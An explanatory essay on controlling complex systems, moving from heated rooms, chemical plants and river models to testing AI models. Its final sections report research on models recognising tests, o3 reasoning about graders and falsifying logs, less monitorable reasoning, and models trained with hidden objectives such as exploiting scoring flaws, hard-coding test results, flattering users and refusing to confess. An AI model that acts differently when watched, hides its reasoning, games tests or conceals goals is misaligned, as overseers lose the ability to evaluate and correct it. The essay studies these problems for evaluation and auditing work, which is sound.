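Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2023 that difficulties like these are typical of complex adaptive systems, whose many components adapt to their surroundings and to one another. For example, a highway built to relieve congestion attracts more drivers, and a new drug that kills most of a population of bacteria leaves resistant survivors. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people became less careful when case numbers fell and more careful when they rose. This helped keep the average number of people each case infected near one, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

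Steinhardt holds that deep neural networks belong in this class, and that the usual engineering methods of reliability, modularity and redundancy are not enough to make them safe. Interactions between components undermine modularity, and redundant components can take over from one another, so changing one has little effect. He argues that even if the components of a network are not agents, as drivers and bacteria are, groups of them might come to behave like agents, and that a network in use is in any case part of a larger system of users, other models and the internet. If writing assistants favour one style, for example, more text in that style will appear online and enter the data for later models. He acknowledged at the time that resistance to change and unintended goals were not yet common in neural networks, but he expected them to become so.

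He suggests that developers should supervise a model well from the beginning of its training, just as a doctor should give enough of an antibiotic to kill all the bacteria, since a low dose selects for resistance. If developers start with evaluators who are easy to fool and improve them gradually, the model could learn to deceive the first ones and get better at deception as the evaluators improve. One reader replied that good supervision is no longer possible once a model is much more capable than its supervisors.

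Another reader found the main claim close to circular. If people call a system complex partly because they find it hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this problem because it is based on interaction and adaptation, not difficulty. His examples are more open to the objection, because control went wrong in nearly all of them. The genetic load driver shows that engineers can sometimes restore modularity even among the interacting parts of a living cell. This is only limited evidence against him, though, since the binding sites in that circuit were not adapting to the device.

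The same critic objected that the examples describe single attempts, whereas people who try repeatedly to control a system get feedback and can do better the next time. This is true of the traffic app. Its first forecasts are useless, but drivers react to a forecast in the same way each time, so a developer who notices the alternation can solve the problem by halving the steps. Bacteria that survive a low dose of an antibiotic are different, because the first treatment changes the population that the second one acts on. Repeated attempts teach a controller how a system responds only if the system's response changes more slowly than the controller learns.

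## Using partial knowledge of what is inside

Engineers usually know something about the inside of a system. For example, they know without a temperature record that a warm room loses heat, and that it loses more the warmer it gets. A model that includes such knowledge can sometimes predict the effect of a change that never occurred in the data. It can also produce a wrong prediction with high confidence in cases where a black-box model could not produce one at all.

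### The gearbox

In *Gears vs Behavior*, LessWrong writer John Wentworth uses a gearbox to explain what knowledge of the inside adds. A crank on one side of a box turns a wheel on the other, and hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from hundreds of thousands of readings. The winning algorithm is extremely accurate, but it fits both a box with three gears and a box with five, because the two can turn the wheel in exactly the same way.

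Wentworth calls a model "gears-level" if someone could prove it wrong by opening the box, even if it had predicted everything visible from outside. Such a model can use evidence that isn't in the readings. Anyone who can see the gears can count their teeth and predict the wheel's rotation without turning the crank. If people always turned the crank by hand during the recording and someone later attaches a motor, the winning algorithm has no data at the motor's speed, but the gears are the same. The box may also have a switch that disconnects the gears. If nobody threw the switch during the recording, only someone who can see what it does can predict what will happen when it is thrown.

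Knowing some of a system's parts helps only while those parts still determine what happens. Predicting how a motor behaves takes more than counting the teeth on its gears. At high speed the gears can overheat or break, and a model that contains only their ratio will still predict that the wheel spins.

Wentworth accepts that a model without gears can predict very well if data are abundant and neither the system nor the range of its inputs changes. He also accepts that a system's behaviour can reveal something about its insides when the investigator already knows what kind of thing they contain. For example, in the nineteenth century the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small biases, which E. T. Jaynes explained in 1979 by considering how people make dice. The last cut is hard to get even, so one pair of opposite faces may be slightly too close together or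 too far apart, and each pip removes a little mass from its face. These two asymmetries accounted for all the bias. They also imply that one die was slightly short between its 3 and its 4, which anyone who found the dice could check with calipers.

### What a mechanism costs

In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth compares learning a mechanism to a capital investment, because it takes a lot of effort at first but the knowledge is then easy to use. He describes an experiment in which groups of people moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best positions by trial and error, but hardly improved at predicting how the wheel would roll with the weights elsewhere. With a different ramp they might have had to start again, whereas someone who had worked out the physics could have calculated the new best positions.

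Suppose a firm needs 6 hours to refit a black-box model each time conditions change. Working out the mechanism and modeling it would take 50 hours, and adapting the new model would then take 1 hour per change. Both approaches take 60 hours in total after ten changes, so a firm that expects only two changes should keep refitting.

Wentworth's claim that knowledge of mechanisms tends to be permanent is too strong for one of his own examples. A company that refinances car loans might learn that people with poor credit usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit score within two years. This pattern is more durable than which advertisement gets the most clicks, but a new bankruptcy law could change it, just as new policies change the relations that Lucas criticised.

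One reader replied that the distinction is a matter of degree, because every model of a mechanism has black boxes at its lowest level. An equation for the rolling wheel that works on any ramp captures more of the mechanism than a list of good settings, but it doesn't explain the laws of physics behind it. Another participant said the distinction is sharp and depends on whether a method uses any internal structure at all. A method that uses even one fact about how a particular system divides into parts no longer applies to every system, but it can be reused on that system and its relatives. Both views can be right, because someone who wants to predict the effect of a new ramp needs only the equation, even if the physics behind it is unexplained.

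A LessWrong author called mr-hire doubts that learning the mechanisms is usually worth the effort. He recommends doing so for one's own field and most important current problems. For everything else, he argues, people can get 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort by learning what kinds of problem a method accepts and what kinds of answer it gives, then finding an expert if they need more. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and he says he was deliberately arguing one side. A listener objected that knowing the inputs and outputs may not be enough to tell whether a method suits an unfamiliar problem.

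### A heat balance for the room

A grey-box model takes its form partly from known mechanism and fits the rest to data. For the heated room, the form comes from the conservation of energy. The heat the room stores over one step equals the heat that comes in minus the heat that leaks out:

C(x[k+1] − x[k]) = ηu[k] − Hx[k].

Here C is the room's heat capacity, meaning the kilowatts needed to warm it by one degree in one step if no heat leaks out. H is the heat loss in kilowatts per degree, and η is the heat the heater delivers for each kilowatt it draws. Rearranging gives the room equation, with 0.9 = 1 − H/C and 0.5 = η/C.

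The record determines these two ratios but not the three separate quantities, so the engineer has to get one of them from another source. Suppose she calculates from the building's plans that C is 2. The data then give a heat loss of 0.2 and a heater strength of 1. If she had taken C to be 4, the predictions would have been the same, but the heater strength would have come out as 2, and a plain electric heater cannot deliver twice the energy it draws. She could not have made this check using only the coefficients 0.9 and 0.5.

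Suppose someone opens the window. Each cubic metre of air that leaves carries away about 1.2 kilojoules per degree of warmth, so a window that exchanges half a cubic metre a second raises H by 0.6, to 0.8. Opening it leaves C and η almost unchanged. The room therefore keeps 0.6 of its warmth per step, as in the earlier example, but the engineer can now calculate this before anyone opens the window.

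If she doesn't know the airflow, one accurate reading is enough. Suppose the room is at 10 degrees with the heater at 2 kilowatts, and the next reading is 7. The heat balance gives

2 × (7 − 10) = 2 − 10H, so H = 0.8,

and she knows at once that a thermostat with K above 3.2 will be unstable. Someone refitting both coefficients of the black-box equation has only 10a + 2b = 7. One solution is a = 0.9 and b = −1, a room in which the heater cools the air. The heat balance also shows that a broken heater can't be the whole explanation, because with no heating at all the room would have fallen only to 9.

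A reading of 9.5 would be harder to explain, because either a heat loss of 0.3 or a heater at half strength would produce it. The engineer could tell which by turning the heater off for one step. The room would then be at 8.08 degrees in the first case and 8.55 in the second. But the equation leaves out cold walls, so if they were the cause, she would probably look for a draught that doesn't exist.

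### Relations that hold across environments

The engineer could use the heat balance to work out which parts of the model an open window would not change. Without such a theory, an analyst can look for relations that have held under several different conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) made this into a statistical method. It starts from the idea that a model based on the causes of an outcome should predict equally well after someone intervenes on those causes or changes the surroundings, while a model based on the outcome's symptoms may predict very badly.

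Suppose a room settles at 5 degrees Celsius per kilowatt of heating, give or take about 1 degree because of wind. A gauge shows the temperature to within 0.1 degrees. In the first week, the heater averages 2 kilowatts and the gauge reads in Celsius. The gauge then predicts the temperature ten times more precisely than the heater setting does. In the second week, the heater averages 1 kilowatt, and someone has switched the gauge to Fahrenheit.

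The method tries every combination of predictors and keeps those whose relation to the temperature is the same in both weeks. The gauge fails, alone or combined with the heater, because one unit on it corresponds to 1 degree Celsius in the first week and 0.56 in the second. Using no predictor fails too, because the average temperature drops from 10 degrees to 5. The heater alone passes, with 5 degrees per kilowatt and the same scatter in both weeks. The method then returns the predictors shared by all the combinations that passed, which here is just the heater.

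If the heater had run the same way in both weeks, the option with no predictors would also have passed, and the method would have reported nothing. The method needs environments that differ, much as system identification needs inputs that vary enough (excitation).

If the method's assumptions hold, every variable it reports is a cause, at a confidence level the analyst chooses. The most demanding assumption is that the changes between environments don't act directly on the outcome. An open window in the second week would violate this by weakening the heater's effect, and the method would reject a genuine cause. The standard version also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both a predictor and the outcome, as the weather does when a thermostat runs the heater. The analyst must not define the environments by the outcome, for example by sorting warm days from cold ones. The test must also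 use the right form of equation, usually a linear one.

The result identifies the heater as a cause but not the mechanism by which the room loses heat, so it doesn't help predict the effect of opening a window.

### Phantom optima

Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested whether physical structure makes a fitted model safe for choosing how to run a chemical plant. In real-time optimisation, a program uses a model of the plant to find the most profitable settings, typically every few hours or days. Dake and colleagues simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate from ethylene, oxygen and acetic acid. A search from many starting points found only one profit peak within the allowed range of settings.

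Their structured models kept the known mass balances and the gas law, and used neural networks in place of the two formulas for reaction rates. Their black-box models used a network for everything that happens in the reactor. They trained 20 versions of each model from different random starting weights and held out 30% of the data for validation. The errors are percentages of the average concentration:

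| Model | Training data | Validation error | Reliably finds the best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Reaction rates | 0.7% | Yes |
| Structured, starting from the model above | Concentrations | 1.5% | No |
| Structured | Concentrations | 2.2% | No |
| Structured | Concentrations with 1% noise | 2.2% | No |
| Black-box | Concentrations | 4.8% | No |
| Black-box | Concentrations with 1% noise | 4.8% | No |

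All six models passed the usual checks, and the 20 versions of each gave nearly identical predictions. Dake and colleagues still judge five of the six useless for real-time optimisation, including three with physical structure. Physical structure reduced the losses but did not prevent them. At worst, the structured models' recommended settings lost just over 30% of the available profit, compared with more than 50% for the black-box models.

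None of these failures involved a distribution shift, because the training data covered exactly the range of settings that the program could choose from. An optimiser relies on the model's slopes, which can be badly wrong even when the model's errors are small. Suppose the true profit is 10 − 0.05(x − 5)², which peaks at x = 5, and a fitted model adds a ripple of 0.1 sin(4x). The model's error is never more than about 1% near the peak. But a search that starts at x = 10 and climbs the model's profit curve stops at a false peak near x = 8, where the true profit is 9.54 instead of 10.

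The one success came from training on reaction rates measured inside the reactor. These measurements gave the networks direct examples of what they had to learn, whereas concentrations reflect only the accumulated effect of the rates. Dake and colleagues then continued training the successful networks on concentration data. The networks drifted away from the good solution, even though they started from it and the data contained no noise. A smaller training step size reduced the drift, but only by keeping the networks near a solution that a real plant operator would not have.

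Using rate laws of the correct form worked as well as taking measurements inside the plant. When Dake and colleagues replaced the networks with these rate laws, leaving nine numbers unknown, about 0.25% of the data was enough. Even with 1% noise, the resulting settings lost only 1.28% of the profit. They could choose the correct form because they had written the plant's equations themselves. An engineer at a real plant usually knows the mass balances but not the exact rate laws, and the structured models failed under those conditions.

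### Mechanisms with changing coefficients

The coefficients may drift even when the equations are right. In *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026) had a program build equations from a list of candidate terms, such as the product of two populations. They then let some coefficients vary, fitting them separately in short time windows. To forecast, they predicted these coefficients from the weather using a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

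They applied the method to a simulated epidemic, a simulated population of consumers and the resource it feeds on, greenhouse gases near oil-sands ponds in Alberta, and cyanobacteria in Alberta's lakes. For comparison, they also used equations with fixed coefficients, a neural network and a method called gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. The forecasts covered 30 days, or five monthly observations for the cyanobacteria. The table gives average errors as percentages of each series' range:

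| Series | Varying coefficients | Fixed coefficients | Neural network | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic: people infected | 9.9 | 14.0 | over 21 | about 21 |
| Consumers | 3.9 | 3.9 | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Resource | 5.4 | 5.1 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Methane | 12.0 | 24.5 | over 25 | over 16 |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 10.8 |

Varying coefficients helped most with the epidemic, in which the true transmission rate changed, and with methane. They made no clear difference for the consumers and their resource, whose true coefficients were constant. The gain was also small for the cyanobacteria, where the neural network did best.

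The large gap between the equations and the other methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equations start from the current size of each population, while the neural network and gradient boosting received only outside conditions such as the weather. For the two simulated systems, Chakraborty and colleagues generated the weather separately from the populations, so it contained no information about them. The comparison between fixed and varying coefficients is fairer because both versions use the current population sizes.

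The paper's abstract gives forecast errors below 6%. That figure matches the results for the settings that performed best on the test periods, but a forecaster could not have known those settings in advance. With settings chosen from earlier data, the errors reached 12%.

### Rivers in another climate

Hydrologists have decades of daily records for hundreds of rivers, so they can compare process-based models with neural networks on a large scale. A process-based model of a catchment, the land that drains to one point on a river, tracks water in stores such as soil, snow and groundwater. The neural network is usually an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which learns from weather and streamflow records and retains information from earlier inputs.

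A common test is to fit a model to one period and check it on another. If the two periods have similar climates, this tests interpolation. In *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, Klemeš (1986) proposed harder tests for harder tasks. To use a model in a changed climate, the modeller first fits it to wet years and tests it on dry ones, or the reverse. To use it on a river without a gauge, the modeller tests it on a neighbouring catchment left out of the fitting. The hardest test changes both the place and the climate. Klemeš regarded passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be adequate. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models* later applied a framework based on his scheme to three models and three catchments in Zimbabwe.

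On rivers with gauges, process-based models have nearly caught up with neural networks. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, started from a simple model that conserves water, then used AI agents to help refine it while keeping to physical constraints. The final model, CaRT⁺, has 14 states and 35 parameters per catchment. The table compares it with two LSTMs by their median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average flow:

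| Country | Catchments | CaRT⁺ | Stateful LSTM | Entity-aware LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 602 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| United States | 593 | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| Australia | 505 | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

The Australian result is the most persuasive because Xia did not use those catchments to develop the model. Averages of three LSTMs still beat averages of CaRT⁺ models by 0.003 to 0.012.

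Neural networks took an early lead in predicting the flow of rivers without gauges. In 2019 Frederik Kratzert and co-authors tested an LSTM on American catchments it had not trained on. Its median score was 0.69, against 0.64 for a conceptual model fitted to each river's own record. Training on hundreds of rivers lets a network learn how soil, slope and climate affect a river's response to rain, which a model can't learn from a single river.

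*Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) describes one kind of hybrid model. An LSTM takes the weather and the catchment's characteristics as input and produces the parameters of a conceptual model called HBV, which calculates the streamflow. Training adjusts the network until the calculated flow matches the observed flow. In 2023 Dapeng Feng and co-authors found that such hybrids roughly matched LSTMs alone when the ungauged rivers were scattered among gauged ones, and surpassed them when a whole region had no gauges and the nearest data were far away.

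Floods are harder to predict. *EvoBench* (2026) compares neural networks trained on data up to 2010 with the US National Water Model, using data from 2011 to 2022. Three of the networks had better Nash–Sutcliffe scores than it did. But on days with the highest 1% of flows, an LSTM underestimated the flow by 34% and a transformer by 27%, compared with 13% for the National Water Model. That model's developers may have calibrated it on some of the test years, which would give it an advantage.

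An earlier study, from 2022, was more favourable to neural networks. Jonathan Frame and co-authors found that LSTMs remained more accurate in extreme events than the National Water Model and a conceptual model, even when the LSTMs had been trained without such events. Forcing the network to conserve water made it less accurate in those events. The two studies used different networks and measures, so they don't settle which approach is better for floods, but a good average score isn't enough reason to choose a model for flood warnings.

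Nobody can yet check a prediction for a river in a much warmer climate, so researchers examine whether the predicted response makes physical sense. In 2022 Sungwook Wi and Scott Steinschneider raised the temperature in models of 15 Californian catchments. Three process-based models all predicted that a smaller share of the rain and snow would reach the rivers, because more would evaporate. An LSTM predicted an increase in some catchments. The process-based models share assumptions about evaporation, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be.

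*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of test with 37 probes that generate artificial weather and check whether a model conserves mass, energy or momentum. Half of the probes compare two or more runs of the same case. For example, a second run may have the same rain but warmer air, which should reduce the flow. An LSTM built for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 probes that could assess it.

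Process-based models did hardly better than the AI models as a group, passing 76% of the probes on which Li and colleagues could score them, against 74%. About half of all possible tests had no result because the models did not output the quantities needed. Most failures were impossible values inside the model or wrong responses to changed inputs, while long-term water budgets usually balanced. A model can therefore contain stores and flows with physical names and still respond wrongly to a change.

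### Different mechanisms, same record

Hydrologists call it equifinality when different mechanisms, or different parameters within one mechanism, fit the same record about equally well. Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same artificial streamflow. One conserved water, and the other sent 15% of its incoming water to a sink that did not appear in its outputs. The models' Nash–Sutcliffe scores were 0.97 and 0.93, respectively, both well above 0.75, the threshold for "very good" in a widely used guideline.

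The difference could matter in a warmer climate. Suppose a catchment receives 1,000 millimetres of rain a year and its river carries away 400. A model that conserves water attributes the other 600 to evaporation. A leaky model might attribute only 450 to evaporation and lose 150 to its hidden sink. If warming raises evaporation by a tenth, river flow falls to 340 millimetres in the first model and 355 in the second. Measurements of evaporation could distinguish the models before the climate changes.

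More streamflow data may not help much. Li and colleagues describe the condition of a catchment with six variables, such as temperature and soil moisture, and divide each into ten levels. This gives a million possible combinations, of which forty years of daily records can cover at most 1.5%.

Flexible hybrids make the problem worse, because the network can compensate for a bad mechanism. Xia cites work showing that hybrids with deliberately damaged physical structures fit almost as well as intact ones, so a high score is little evidence that such a model's mechanism is right. Mount, Dawson and Abrahart (2013), in *Legitimising data-driven models*, found a related problem in purely neural river models when they calculated how strongly each forecast depended on each input. The internal behaviour of the best-fitting complex models could be less sensible than that of simpler models that scored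 only slightly lower. This check relies on hydrologists knowing what sensible behaviour looks like.

The usual margins of error don't account for the possibility that the assumed mechanism is wrong. Suppose the heated room loses 0.15 kilowatts per degree through its walls and 0.05 through draughts, but an engineer assumes the reverse. She can't detect the mistake from temperature records, because they determine only the total, here to within 5%. The owner then seals all the draughts and runs the heater at 2 kilowatts. The engineer's model predicts that the room will settle 40 degrees above the outdoor temperature, plus or minus 2, but it settles only 13.3 degrees above. Her prediction is three times too high, whereas a black-box model would have given no prediction for sealed draughts. She could have avoided the error by measuring the airflow through the gaps before the owner sealed them.

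## Judging AI models by their behaviour and by their internals

An AI model contains billions of numbers, called weights. A developer who has the weights can reproduce every calculation the model performs and still not know why it answers one question and refuses another. People understand only some of the mechanisms that the weights implement, so they often test the model as a black box. Outside testers may have no alternative, because many of them can only send the model text and read its replies.

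### Inputs, state and output

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The inputs are whatever comes from outside the model: the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompt, retrieved documents, and the results of tools such as a web search. The outputs are the tokens the model produces, including its requests to use tools.

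During a conversation the weights stay fixed, so the state is the sequence of tokens so far, called the context. Anyone who has the weights and the context can calculate the probabilities for the next token without knowing anything else about the past. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and these notes are also part of the state. If an assistant notes a user's nut allergy in March and leaves almonds out of a recipe in June, an observer who sees only the June conversation can't explain the omission.

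A model can respond differently because its context has changed, even though its mapping from context to output probabilities is the same. If a prompt contains three sample answers in French, the model will probably write the fourth in French too, then return to English in the next conversation with the same weights. Further training changes the weights, so the same context can then lead to different probabilities.

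Suppose an assistant refuses a request on Monday and grants it on Tuesday. A developer who kept both contexts and both sets of weights can run each combination 100 times and count how often the model grants the request:

| | Monday's context | Tuesday's context |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's weights | 5 | 5 |
| Tuesday's weights | 60 | 60 |

Here the weights caused the difference. If the two 60s had been in the right-hand column, the context would have caused it. A single run of each would show little, because the software draws tokens at random.

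An outside tester can't make this comparison if the company has replaced the weights unannounced under the same product name. He can run a fixed set of prompts every week and watch for a jump in the results, as an engineer watches the errors in a model's predictions for a room. But a jump could also come from a change in the company's standing instructions to the model, which he usually can't see.

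### What behavioural tests can establish

Behavioural tests measure what users will encounter. Testers don't need a theory of what happens inside the model, so they can give the same test to two models with entirely different designs. They can also find that a model gives dangerous advice even if they don't know what mechanism produced it.

Testers can also estimate how often a model misbehaves. If a tester draws 3,000 user conversations at random and the model misbehaves in none of them, he can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost a thousand failures in that time. The estimate also holds only for the weights tested and the mix of conversations sampled.

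*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to accumulate such evidence instead of starting again with each question. The proposed record contains all the observations of a model's behaviour, a simpler model that reproduces every one of them, and rules for revising the simpler model when a new observation doesn't fit. The paper demonstrates this on a neural network that predicts from physical measurements whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, has reached a target age. The simpler model consists of "boxes", each of which gives one answer when up to three measurements fall within certain ranges. Of 4,177 observations, 187 led to a revision, and the final 20 boxes reproduced all 4,177.

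Müller and colleagues do not claim that the boxes describe the network's reasoning or will match its answers to new inputs. Moore's theorem about finite experiments supports the second caution. They also assume that the network stays fixed. If its developer retrains it, the recorded answers may no longer be correct. Müller and colleagues suggest starting a new record, perhaps with the old inputs, and leave methods for models that change to future work.

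### When the model can recognise the test

A model with fixed weights can behave differently in tests than in real conversations only if something in the context is different. For example, test questions may be unusually tidy, or the situation may be contrived. If every test contains such a cue and real conversations don't, the test results can't show the cue's effect, just as readings taken in constant sunshine couldn't show the sun's effect on the heated room. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tests might therefore misbehave in 1% of real conversations or in 20% of them.

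Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, in *EvalDetectBench*. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

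The measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model had the highest.

These figures measure what the models can do when asked directly, not whether a model would notice a test unprompted or act differently if it did. The method also depends on models answering honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. Some of the cues may have little to do with testing. When models judged real conversations, 11.25% of the variation in their scores depended on which model had written the replies.

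That complicates an obvious remedy, taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one, because the earlier replies still have another model's style. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages, the identity of the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation. Real conversations also rarely contain the dangerous situations that safety testers most want to examine.

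Building more convincing scenarios is also difficult. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of the testing organisation Apollo Research explains that a realistic scenario can seem fake to a model with false beliefs. His team wrote a test for OpenAI's o4-mini series in which the model had to learn something about its successor. The model would not accept that an o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so the team changed the whole set-up.

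### From 2% to 20.6%

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave alignment tests to an early and a late version of the model from an experimental training run that rewarded it for solving tasks. These tests check whether a model acts as its developer intends, for instance by reporting results truthfully. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% for the early version to 20.6% for the late one. The training included no alignment tests and came before any safety training.

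The 20.6% figure counts only the recognition that the model put in writing. The model may have recognised more tests without mentioning them, so the figure is better read as a lower limit.

The rise also does not prove that the model became better at recognising tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the same training run. When they asked the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test, its accuracy had not significantly improved during training. It may just have become more likely to mention tests. On capability tests, it never wrote that it was in an alignment test.

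More awareness did not necessarily mean better or worse behaviour either. In one test, the model answers a private survey about its own upgrades and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training it reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning.

Hobbhahn describes an experiment that tested the effect of awareness more directly. When researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, it decreased. Neither change accounted for all of the misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a less worrying finding by Knecht and co-authors, that a reasoning model's statements about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. Because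 these results differ, testers have to measure the effect for each model and test.

Safety training can make a model's written reasoning harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, the late version from the experimental run reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored in 54.9% of samples, and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released o3, these figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The figures are consistent with both explanations OpenAI offers, that the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons or that it may have learned not to write such reasoning down.

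In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning that someone reading it can learn less about what the model is doing. A model like this could recognise tests often but write very little about them.

An outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of a frontier model because the model so often wrote that it was being tested, according to Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau's *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), Apollo Research accepts that black-box tests have been valuable as a preliminary check before release, but argues that evaluators looking for deception now also need access to the model's internals.

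### Testing an idea about the inside

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model's internal activity represents and how it affects the output. Heidari and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness in six models whose weights are public.

Heidari and colleagues began by recording activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes for each token. A layer of a mid-sized model produces about 4,000 of them per token. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for the evaluator prompts from the average for the real-user prompts.

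With only two numbers per token, the averages might be (3, 1) for real users and (1, 2) for evaluators. The difference, (2, −1), is the proposed direction for "real use". To score a new prompt, the researcher multiplies its first number by 2 and subtracts the second. The two averages score 5 and 0. A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 3, which is slightly closer to the real-use average. This kind of readout is called a linear probe, and the study of networks trained on planetary orbits used linear probes to look for gravitational force.

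Heidari and colleagues then checked the probe on other prompts, taken from real conversations and from a published test of honesty. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for all six models. However, the probe's score barely predicted whether a model would mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, partly because the models hardly ever mentioned it.

A probe that separates two kinds of prompt may be detecting something the model never uses. Researchers check this by changing the model's activations. Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of four models towards the "evaluator" side while the models were generating text. If the direction means what they proposed, the models should write more about being tested, and they did. Their average score for such statements rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way did not consistently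 lower the score, which was already close to zero. Strong pushes can also break a model, and at some settings one of the four returned nothing.

The result is good evidence that this direction can influence the models' output about tests. It is less certain that the models normally rely on it, because an artificial change along the direction can be larger than any that occurs in ordinary use.

OpenAI got a different result from the same kind of experiment on o3. In some tests, pushing the model towards "evaluation" and pushing it towards "deployment" both removed the misbehaviour. If the direction represented the difference between evaluation and deployment, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya concluded that this distinction was the wrong concept, at least for o3, which they could not have learned from a probe's accuracy alone.

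Researchers also have to check that a probe detects more than the wording of the prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only the text. On other prompts, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, which means they were partly detecting alarming language.

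### Auditing experiments

Researchers can test how much access to a model's internals helps by giving the model a hidden objective and having others look for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not.

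This comparison suggests that access helps, but not necessarily that interpretability does. The successful teams could search the training data, which described the flaws. Only one team lacked access, and it may have failed for other reasons.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the experiment repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

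The agent could always chat with the model. Some of its extra tools left the inside alone but changed how it prompted the model. It could have the model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply that the agent had begun. Other tools read or changed the activations. The table gives success rates across all the models:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
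|---|---|---|
| Text continuation, with a helper model writing many prompts | No | 58.0% |
| User's next message, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Replies begun by the agent, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three prompting methods did better than ordinary chat only when a helper model wrote the prompts. Without that help, the agent never used text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Pushing the model towards honesty did harm because the model then falsely reported having faults, and the agent spent its time on them.

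How much the tools helped also depended on how the model had learned its secret behaviour and how strongly it had been trained not to confess. When the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively mild training against confessing, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When that training was stronger, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

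One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. On one model that secretly opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour through ordinary chat in one run out of 16. With the autoencoder, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. With each of two prompting tools, it succeeded in 15.

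In a model that cheated by writing the expected test results into its code, the autoencoder also found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. These were a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A better investigator might have followed the clue up, so the low scores for such tools measure how well this agent could use them and don't establish how much information the activations contain.

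The two results are compatible because Marks's successful teams had training data that Sheshadri and colleagues' agent lacked. Both studies used planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a narrow behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually in ordinary training.

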